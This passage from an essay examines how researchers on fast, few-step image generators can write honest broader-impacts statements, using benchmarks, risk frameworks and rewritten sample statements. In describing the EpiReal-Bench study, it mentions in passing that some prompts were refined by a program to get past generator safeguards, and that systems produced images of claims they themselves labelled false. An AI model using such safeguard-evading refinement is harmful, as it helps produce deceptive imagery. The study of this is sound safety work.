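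MeanFlow took longer to be applied to text prompts. It appeared in May 2025, and most follow-up work stayed with ImageNet's category labels. In April 2026, *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to BLIP3o-NEXT, an open text-to-image model that normally takes 30 steps, using about 170,000 training examples. The table gives GenEval scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column divides the number of steps by the score after training, which roughly estimates the number of steps needed to get one correct picture if the user retries after each failure.

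| Steps | BLIP3o-NEXT without MeanFlow | With MeanFlow | Steps per correct picture with MeanFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 0.91 | Not given | Not given |

The original model needs about 33 steps per correct picture at its normal setting. On HPSv2, it scores about 29 to 30 for anime, concept art and paintings, and the four-step version scores within 0.3 points of that.

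GenEval is more informative than FID here because it gives something like a success rate. The one-step version fails more often than the others but still uses the least computation per correct picture, not counting the work of checking. But GenEval counts a picture as correct if it contains, say, two clocks or a red cup to the left of a dog. A forger needs a particular scene that other people will accept as real, and the success rate for that could be much lower.

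The same MeanFlow training failed on another open model, SANA-1.5, which then scored only about 0.5 in four steps, though it still scored above 0.8 in 20. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. A model that takes many steps can correct an early misreading of the prompt, but a one-step model can't, so the encoder has to separate similar prompts clearly. ImageNet's category labels are already easy to tell apart, so a good ImageNet result can make a method look more ready for text prompts than it is.

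These examples show that ImageNet methods can be adapted for text-to-image generation in less than a year, so authors can't rule out a transfer just because they used ImageNet. We can't tell from them how often such methods become useful text-to-image tools. Researchers rarely write papers about methods that nobody managed to extend, so published successes overstate the chances.

### When the reassurance is fair

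A model trained only on ImageNet categories is of little use for deception. Its user can ask for a volcano or a golden retriever but can't name a politician, describe a scene or add a headline. Someone could use a picture of a volcano to support a false report of an eruption, but an open text-to-image model would make a better picture and could place the volcano behind a recognizable town. Releasing the ImageNet model therefore adds almost no risk, even if it has a record FID.

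The models that Hemmat and colleagues trained accept written captions, but their best GenEval score is 0.291, far below the 0.90 of the four-step BLIP3o-NEXT. They also make small images and often misplace objects. Even if the team had released them, a forger would have had little reason to choose them over free alternatives.

This reassurance applies to the checkpoint (the file of trained weights), not to the method. How much more work it would take to misuse the method depends on the paper. DMD2 was released with finished text-to-image models, so no further work was needed. For MeanFlow, it took eleven months of research by other people before Zhao and colleagues published a text-to-image version, which worked on one of the two models they tried.

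### Why a better score does not predict more misuse

Benchmarks are equally poor evidence for a warning about misuse. A better FID would increase misuse only if the pictures were more convincing to people, the improvement mattered to someone who could already use other tools, and that person then made more fakes or more harmful ones. Benchmark scores measure only part of the first condition.

A model's GenEval ranking is a poor guide to how likely it is to be used for fakes. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, BLIP3o-NEXT scores 0.91 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scores 0.84. These scores don't reflect that OpenAI's service reaches vastly more people, or that BLIP3o-NEXT runs without a company monitoring the prompts. Most misleading pictures on X are still miscaptioned or edited, so a small gain in prompt-following may not matter at all to the people who post them.

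Authors can still name a risk that their benchmark doesn't measure. Yin and colleagues mention misinformation and fake profiles in their impact statement, although none of their experiments tests either. Yang and colleagues warn that higher-quality generators could help people make deceptive content. Both warnings reasonably describe what could happen, but the FID results aren't evidence that it will.

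### Three layers of evidence

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose a framework for collecting better evidence. They worked at Google DeepMind, which also builds image generators. They borrow an idea from safety engineering, that testing each part of a complex system separately can miss dangers that arise when people use it. They therefore divide evaluation into three layers: what the AI system can produce, how people interact with it, and how it affects society, the economy or the environment.

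Misinformation is one of their examples. A capability test can show that a model produces false content. Whether anyone is misled also depends on who uses the model, where the content appears and whether it carries a clear label. Damage to public knowledge depends further on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. For a few-step generator, the layers could lead to these tests:

| Layer | Question | Possible test |
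|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the fast model show a false event as convincingly as the slow one? | Give both the same prompts and compare the results |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the pictures, and does speed help someone make them? | Experiments with viewers and with users |
| Systemic impact | Do more people encounter or believe fakes after a fast model comes out? | Compare trends before and after its release |

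A weak result in one layer can't replace a result from another. A model might be able to produce excellent fakes that nobody bothers to make, or it might produce crude ones that still humiliate the person they show. Weidinger and colleagues don't require the tests to be done in any particular order, and they suggest using forecasts or comparisons with similar technologies where the wider effects aren't yet visible.

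An October 2023 survey of published safety tests for generative AI found that most tested capabilities and about three quarters dealt with text. Tests involving people were rare. The survey is three years old, so its counts don't describe the field today, but recent papers on few-step generators show the same imbalance.

### A benchmark for false claims

*EpiReal-Bench*, from October 2026, is more relevant to misuse. For *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote and collected 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organizations, 100 in each of ten areas such as elections, health and disasters. Five people checked that each claim was false, specific and plausible. The team then turned each claim into ten prompts, each asking for an image in a different format, for a total of 10,000 prompts. The formats included newspaper pages, social media posts, official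 documents and documentary photographs.

The researchers gave the prompts to four commercial image generators. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how completely it conveyed the false claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same systems whether each claim was false.

| Image generator | Success, all formats | Success, social media posts | Success, documentary photographs | Claims recognized as false |
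|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 93.9% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 55.8% | 68.4% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Grok's image generator (xAI) | 89.4% | 94.7% | 74.6% | 58.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 73.2% | 91.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% |

When asked, OpenAI's and Google's systems labeled every claim as false, but they still generated images of most of them. Ye and colleagues conclude that safeguards check what a picture shows but not what it asserts. A picture of a newspaper page, for example, contains no violent or sexual content to trigger an ordinary filter.

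They attribute the low success rate for documentary photographs to stronger safeguards. The scoring could also explain it, because a fake newspaper page can include the whole claim in its headline, while a photograph usually can't show who did what, or when. In the three systems with low success rates, photographs still scored about 4 out of 5 on average, which suggests that many conveyed most of the claim but missed the strict threshold. People trying to deceive others can add the rest in a caption, so the benchmark may understate how useful such photographs are to them.

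Ye and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate how authentic pictures looked, based on features such as layout, lettering and visible errors. Each person rated 100 pictures from a set of 1,000, and the pictures from GPT-Image-2 got high ratings in every format. Some of them came from prompts that a program had refined to get past safeguards, so the ratings don't describe ordinary requests alone. The set also contained no real pictures for comparison. A high rating for authenticity doesn't mean that the viewer believed the claim, and the team acknowledges that it did not measure effects on beliefs.

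The benchmark doesn't compare AI with older methods, such as editing a screenshot, which can produce a fake social media post in a few minutes. It therefore measures what the systems can do but not how much they add to the existing risk. It also doesn't compare fast and slow versions of the same model. Ye and colleagues write that cheaper generation moves the bottleneck from creating content to checking it, but none of their experiments varied the cost. Few-step students could do worse on this benchmark than their teachers, because most of its formats depend on legible text.

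### Tests with viewers and users

A test of deception needs real pictures as well as fake ones. Otherwise, a viewer who calls everything fake gets a perfect score. A common remedy is to average the two success rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of fakes called fake + share of real pictures called real) / 2

Viewers who guess or call everything fake score 50% on average. To test a few-step generator, researchers could show different viewers the slow and fast models' versions of the same scene, mixed with real photographs. If viewers averaged 70% with the slow model's pictures and 78% with the fast one's, the fast model's fakes would be easier to spot, so a deceiver would be trading some believability for speed. If both averaged 70%, the fast model would deceive viewers equally well with less computing. The pictures should appear with captions, as they would online, because viewers often judge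 the claim together with the picture.

A test of what the tool adds to a person's abilities would need users. Researchers could randomly give volunteers different tools and one hour to produce a news photograph of an invented event. A separate group would then see the results among real photographs, and a volunteer would succeed if at least half of the viewers took the fake for real. The results might look like this invented example:

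| Tools | Volunteers who succeed |
|---|---|
| Photo editor and web search | 30% |
| The same, plus a slow image generator | 55% |
| The same, plus its four-step version | 58% |

Here, image generation raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, and speed adds only 3. These results would strongly support a warning about image generators in general but offer little support for one about the few-step method. Researchers should repeat the test with a five-minute limit, which could favor the fast model much more. They could also ask for 20 different pictures instead of one to test bulk production, where computing costs matter most.

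## What can a broader-impacts statement honestly claim?

Few researchers working on faster image generation will run experiments with viewers and users. They can still write an honest statement by reporting how many passes their model takes, what hardware it needs, what they are releasing and which safeguards they tried. Most don't know whether faster generation leads to more misuse, and they can say so.

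### Six steps for judging added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging a model's marginal risk. It adapts them from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The steps were meant for comparing openly released models with closed models or older tools, but researchers can choose other baselines. For a few-step paper, the natural baselines are the slow teacher and the best fast model already available.

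| Step | What the authors of a few-step paper can do | What they usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Name the harmful act, who would commit it and with what equipment | They can complete this step |
| Describe the existing risk | Cite published counts and name the tools people already use | Count fakes themselves |
| Describe existing defenses | List filters, laws and takedown services, and cite tests of them | Judge how well laws and platforms work |
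| Give evidence of added risk | Compare cost and unsafe pictures with the teacher and with rival fast models | Show whether people make more fakes or harm more victims |
| Judge how easy the new risk is to defend against | Try filters, erasure, watermarks and detectors on the student | Predict how platforms, police and forgers will adapt |
| State uncertainty and assumptions | List what they assumed and what they did not test | They can complete this step |

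Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to say how a misuse would happen and what resources the person behind it has. "Disinformation" is too broad to meet that standard. "Someone with a gaming PC makes sexual images of a classmate" is specific enough, and it helps a reader see that saving a few seconds per picture would make little difference. "A website sells such images to thousands of customers" is a separate threat, because its operator pays for computing in bulk.

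Sexual images made without consent are one of two threats that the team worked through in full. People had long made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older AI techniques. Defenses already relied largely on stopping distribution, for example through a nonprofit that coordinates takedowns across platforms. The team judged that open image models add considerable risk because users can adapt a model to one particular person, people without expertise can then use the adapted version, and anyone can get around the built-in guardrails. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so the team thinks nobody can stop their spread. It does think that action against the adapted models and the finished images is feasible.

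None of the team's reasons for finding that open models add risk is about speed. The slow teacher of a four-step student would already offer the same customization and weak guardrails. A few-step paper therefore can't cite that finding as evidence about its own method.

A fall in cost doesn't establish added risk either. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps for assessing added risk to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was Musser's cost analysis of propaganda, which showed that language models make posts cheaper. Kapoor's team objected that it did not examine whether anyone wants more such posts, whether the posts influence people, or what distribution costs. Researchers who publish few-step generators usually have less to go on than Musser did, because they know only the saving on each picture. Kapoor's team adds that an incomplete analysis isn't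 necessarily wrong but can't show added risk by itself.

The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, examined AI-made images of child sexual abuse. They identified the groups that share such images and found that photorealistic computer-made ones made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. They traced most of the computer-made images to Stable Diffusion and assessed legal and technical defenses. This was a separate research project, and a paragraph in an appendix can't reasonably be expected to do as much.

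Authors can still help others assess misuse. Kapoor and colleagues give the future cost of running models as an example of an assumption that could change an estimate of misuse, and a few-step paper contains that kind of figure. They also admit that their framework provides no way to weigh added risk against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Even an author who completed all six steps of the framework would have no basis for writing that "the benefits outweigh the risks".

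### Six kinds of claim

Most sentences in these statements make one of six kinds of claim. The figures in the sample wordings are invented.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that would justify it | Wording that stays within the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fact | Timings and memory use on named hardware, against a named baseline | "On an A100, our model takes 0.5 seconds per picture and its teacher takes 5.3." |
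| Conditional claim | A plausible way for speed to help a particular group | "People who run open models to make fakes could make them more cheaply." |
| Comparison of risk | The same test on both models, with a margin of error | "On 1,000 explicit prompts, we can rule out a rise in nudity of more than 4 points." |
| Claim about a safeguard | A test of that safeguard on the new model | "This detector caught 93% of our pictures." |
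| Claim about release | A list of the released files and their terms of use | "We release code but no trained models." |
| Forecast about society | Data on misuse that separate speed from other causes | "We do not know whether faster generation will increase misuse." |

A measured speedup can be misleading, depending on the baseline. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts each image at low resolution and adds fine detail only in the later steps. The paper reports generating images up to 7.8 times as fast as the open model Z-Image at 50 steps, but the fast version also takes only 7 steps. In the paper's tests, Z-Image with 7 steps and no other change is already 5.97 times as fast, so the new method contributes a further factor of about 1.3. It also produces better images than the plain 7-step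 version, according to a score that predicts human preference. On FLUX.1 schnell, which already takes four steps, the method adds a factor of 1.2. The smaller factors are the right ones for a sentence about misuse, because a misuser can already reduce the number of steps or download a four-step model.

A claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove, so it is easy to write without much thought. It is more informative when authors say what the outcome depends on. Xiao and colleagues write that their method could make disinformation, impersonation and spam cheaper, "depending on the pretrained model and release setting". This is better than a general warning, because a faster model helps misusers less behind a monitored service than when they can run it themselves. Xiao and colleagues could also have said that the riskier case applies, since their experiments use models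 that anyone can download.

Authors who promise that a method will widen access should apply the same reasoning to misuse. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found 17 statements among 300 that said a method would make technology available to more people. They single out one, by Hong and colleagues, as an exception because it also discussed the harm. Hong and colleagues wrote that an image generator that makes content creation easier can also lower the technical barrier for misusers, and they named deepfakes.

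Comparisons of risk are often the weakest sentences in these statements. In another statement from that sample, Biggs and colleagues argue that a method which "does not introduce a radical new capability" is unlikely to help people misuse technology they already have. Like Liu and colleagues' argument about inherited risk, this is a guess about behavior based on a fact about capability. It can also be wrong about the pictures few-step students produce, as the tests in *Haste Makes Waste?* showed. An author who wants to write "no more risk than the teacher" should at least run the same prompts through both the student and the teacher.

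Such a test, with 1,000 prompts and five pictures per prompt, requires 5,000 pictures from each model. At the illustrative speeds used earlier, 5.3 seconds per picture for a slow model and 0.5 for a four-step one, the whole test takes about eight hours on one rented chip and costs about $16. Testing larger models would cost several times as much, but still little compared with training most student models.

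Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of unsafe pictures from the two models, and each makes n independent pictures, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 1,000 pictures per model and a rate of 25% for both, the margin of error is 3.8 percentage points, so the student could be almost 4 points worse without the test detecting it. More pictures per prompt would narrow the margin, but the same number of pictures from new prompts would narrow it more, because pictures from one prompt tend to be similar. Even a large test would support only a claim about nudity on those prompts, not a broader claim about "risk".

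### A safeguard that failed its test

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) give the best early example of a tested claim about safeguards in *Efficient Spatially Sparse Inference for Conditional GANs and Diffusion Models*. When a user edits a small part of a picture, their method saves time by recomputing only that area and reusing stored calculations for the rest. In their discussion of societal impact, they warn that malicious users could create fake content, and they report how a forensic detector performed on their own results.

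| Model used for the edits | Type of model | Detector's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GauGAN | An older generator that needs one pass | 97.2% |
| DDPM | A diffusion model, here with 50 steps | 56.6% |
| Progressive Distillation | A distilled diffusion model, here with 5 steps | 52.4% |

Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures. If half the pictures are fake, guessing scores about 50%, so the detector was nearly useless on both diffusion models. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between diffusion models and GauGAN's type of network, and call for detectors designed for diffusion models. Without the test, they could have written that detectors "still apply", and most readers would have believed them.

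The result is not evidence that fewer steps make images harder to detect, because the two diffusion models differ in more than their number of steps and the 4.2-point gap between them could have other causes. The team's discussion also gives no scores for the same models without the speed-up, which readers would need to judge whether the new method itself made detection harder. A similar test today should include that comparison and use a current detector, since the best ones now do far better on few-step images.

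If a filter catches all n unsafe pictures in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 pictures without a miss, an author can claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than roughly 1% of similar pictures, but not that it catches everything.

Authors should also say who is supposed to apply each safeguard. Nanayakkara and colleagues found 22 statements that recommended measures without saying who should take them. Kapoor and colleagues advise developers of open models to separate the measures they have taken from those they leave to others. Instead of "Watermarks should be used", authors could write "Our software adds a watermark by default, and anyone who offers the model as a service will need to install their own filter".

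### Claims about release and about society

Authors control what they release, so their claims about it should be the easiest to get right. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to shorten language models' answers, contradicts itself about its code. A note on the first page gives a place to find the code, one checklist answer describes code as the main new release, and another states that the authors are not currently releasing any. Readers therefore can't tell what anyone, including a misuser, could download.

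Xiao and colleagues are clearer. They release no datasets or trained models, only code and a demonstration that run existing models. They add that these models "remain subject to their access terms, safeguards, and usage restrictions". This wording suggests more restrictions than there are, because Z-Image and several of the other models come with the Apache License 2.0, which doesn't limit what people use them for. The safeguards are also uncertain when people run the code at home, because filters are optional there. A more exact statement would list each model's restrictions and filters.

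A paper on few-step generators almost never contains the evidence needed to support forecasts about society, such as "our method will democratize creativity" or "our method will not increase misuse". Authors can usually replace a forecast with the measurement behind it. For example, if they measured an 80% drop in energy per image, they could report that instead of promising a smaller carbon footprint, and add that total energy use depends on how many images people make.

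### A stock statement, tested and rewritten

Suppose a team has trained a one-step generator on ImageNet, without a teacher, and releases only the training code. The team adds this invented but typical statement:

> Our method makes image generation accessible to everyone and reduces its carbon footprint. Like any generative model, it could be misused to spread disinformation, but it inherits this risk from existing models and adds no new risk. Existing safeguards such as watermarks and detectors still apply. We believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

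"Accessible to everyone" is an exaggeration, because the model needs as much memory as a slower model of the same size. The claim about carbon is a forecast, and the team measured time but not energy.

The sentence on disinformation is true of image generators in general but includes nothing specific to this one. Users of this generator can choose only from category labels, which makes it a poor tool for deception. The sentence also doesn't mention speed, which is the only thing the team has changed.

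Calling the risk "inherited from existing models" would be false, since this model was trained without a teacher model, and saying that it "adds no new risk" would be too absolute. The team could reasonably say that its trained models are of little use to a forger, but that other people might adapt the method to text prompts.

The team didn't test any watermarks or detectors, so it doesn't know how well they work on its images. It also didn't measure the benefits or risks to society, so it can't say which are larger.

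A version that stays within the evidence, again with invented figures, could read:

> Our model makes a 256×256 picture in one network pass, compared with 100 for our baseline flow model. On an A100 chip, the time per picture falls from 2 seconds to 0.04. Memory use is unchanged, and we did not measure energy use. Our trained models accept only ImageNet categories, so users cannot ask for a named person or a particular event. We release the training code but not the models. Other people could adapt the method to text prompts. If it worked there, it would reduce the computing time per picture for everyone, including people who make sexual images of others without consent or run fake accounts in bulk. These people can already use open four-step models, so we expect our method to add little to misuse, but we have no data on it. We did not try watermarks or detectors on our pictures. Anyone who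 uses our code to train a text-to-image model should test both before releasing it.

The expectation that the method will "add little" is a judgment, but it is acceptable because the team gives its reason and admits it has no data. A reader who knows of a threat where one step matters more than four can then disagree. A cautious team could leave the judgment out.

A team that releases a text-to-image model has more to explain, because anyone can use the model at once. It also has something to test:

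> We release a four-step version of an open text-to-image model. It takes 4 network passes per picture instead of 100 and needs the same memory. Anyone who downloads it can make pictures with less computation, including sexual images of real people and fake news photographs. The original model and other four-step models can already make both, so we expect our release to add little for someone who wants one picture. Automated services could gain more, but we have no data on them. On 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, a nudity checker flagged 32% of the four-step model's pictures and 25% of the original's. We then erased nudity from the weights we release, which cut the rate to 5%, though users may be able to reverse this. One detector caught 93% of our pictures and 96% of the original's. Our software adds a watermark and filters pictures by default, but users can turn both off. We did not test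 whether people believe the pictures or whether the watermark survives cropping.

This statement is more useful because it includes two unfavorable results. A company that wants to build the model into an app can learn from them that it needs its own filter. If the team had run no tests, the honest second paragraph would be one sentence saying so. Releasing the model publicly without testing it would be hard to excuse, because the tests require few resources.

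### Objections to writing statements at all

Researchers who build image generators are rarely experts on propaganda or sexual abuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite Eytan Adar's worry that computer scientists who try to predict ethical problems will produce something closer to "speculative fiction". This is a good objection to forecasts, but authors need no special training to report the number of passes, the files they release or the results of a safety test. They do need outside knowledge to choose a realistic threat, which they can get from published studies or, as researchers who favor participatory methods suggest, from people the technology is likely to affect. Someone who helps victims remove images from the internet could probably correct a vague paragraph quickly.

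About half of the ethically flagged papers that Nishi and colleagues traced showed no visible change, which is evidence for the complaint that statements change nothing. Timing is part of the reason. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors in 2020 probably wrote their statements near the end of the project, when the research was done. A team that drafts its statement before training the student model can still plan a safety test or decide not to release the weights.

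A statement can also help readers without changing the paper. By publishing the detector scores, Li and colleagues warned anyone who relied on that detector, though the scores didn't alter their editing method. A statement that names only "potential misuse" gives readers nothing comparable to act on, so the complaint is fair for many statements.

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes negligence, the failure to foresee and reduce a risk, from recklessness, going ahead despite an unreasonable risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that writing broader-impacts statements can reduce both, because authors think about harms and propose ways to limit them. The case for reducing negligence is stronger, since advising other people to add watermarks does little to make a release less reckless if it is too dangerous.

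Although some authors worry that naming a risk advertises it, general terms such as "deepfake" reveal nothing new to the people who make sexual fakes, who already share guides and tools on their own forums. Details can be more dangerous. A working prompt that defeats a filter helps misusers directly, so authors can publish the filter's failure rate and send the prompt privately to its developer. Whether to publish a detector's poor test results is a harder question, because a low score also shows forgers which detector to ignore. But forgers can learn this by running a public detector on their own pictures, while a newsroom that trusts the detector may never check it, so publication probably helps the newsroom more.

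Authors who express uncertainty can look evasive, and sometimes they are. "Our method may raise certain societal concerns" would fit almost any paper. "We tested for nudity but not for deception" also acknowledges uncertainty, but readers can see from it what remains to be tested. Authors can avoid most of the suspicion by stating what they measured without hedging and keeping words like "could" for what they did not measure. They may still fear that reviewers will punish them for candor. In its guidelines, which Yu and colleagues reproduce with their answers, NeurIPS says that it tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, and warns that it would be worse if reviewers found the gaps themselves. This appears under the question on limitations, not the one on broader impacts, so it may reassure authors but doesn't guarantee the same treatment for broader-impacts statements.

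### When "not applicable" is defensible

Authors can defend answering "N/A" to the NeurIPS question on safeguards much more often than to the one on broader impacts, because on the safeguards question it means only that they are not releasing anything with a high risk of misuse.

| What the authors contribute | Broader impacts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about sampling error, with no new method | "N/A" is defensible | "N/A" |
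| A one-step method tested on ImageNet, code only | "Yes", with a short discussion | "N/A" |
| A trained ImageNet model | "Yes", with a short discussion | "N/A", because users can choose only categories |
| Code that speeds up existing text-to-image models | "Yes" | "N/A" is arguable; name the models and their filters |
| A trained text-to-image model | "Yes" | "Yes", or "No" with a reason; "N/A" is not defensible |

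Theoretical work has the strongest case for answering "N/A" on broader impacts, though theorists disagree about this. In 27 of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, researchers argued that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while in 30 they described their work as theoretical but still discussed possible or indirect effects. A proof that a sampler's error shrinks at a certain rate may never affect anyone outside the field. But researchers who use that proof to design a faster sampler and praise its savings in their introduction are already claiming an effect on users, so they should answer "Yes".

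Authors who see an impact but have not discussed it can legitimately answer "No", as Yu and colleagues did for their paper on language models. In their justification, they acknowledge that making capable models cheaper to run could make deceptive content easier to produce. They call the paper's lack of any such discussion a notable omission and recommend adding one. Moving two sentences from the justification into the paper would have given it a reasonable impact statement and let them answer "Yes". Their "N/A" on safeguards is easier to defend, because they release no trained model.
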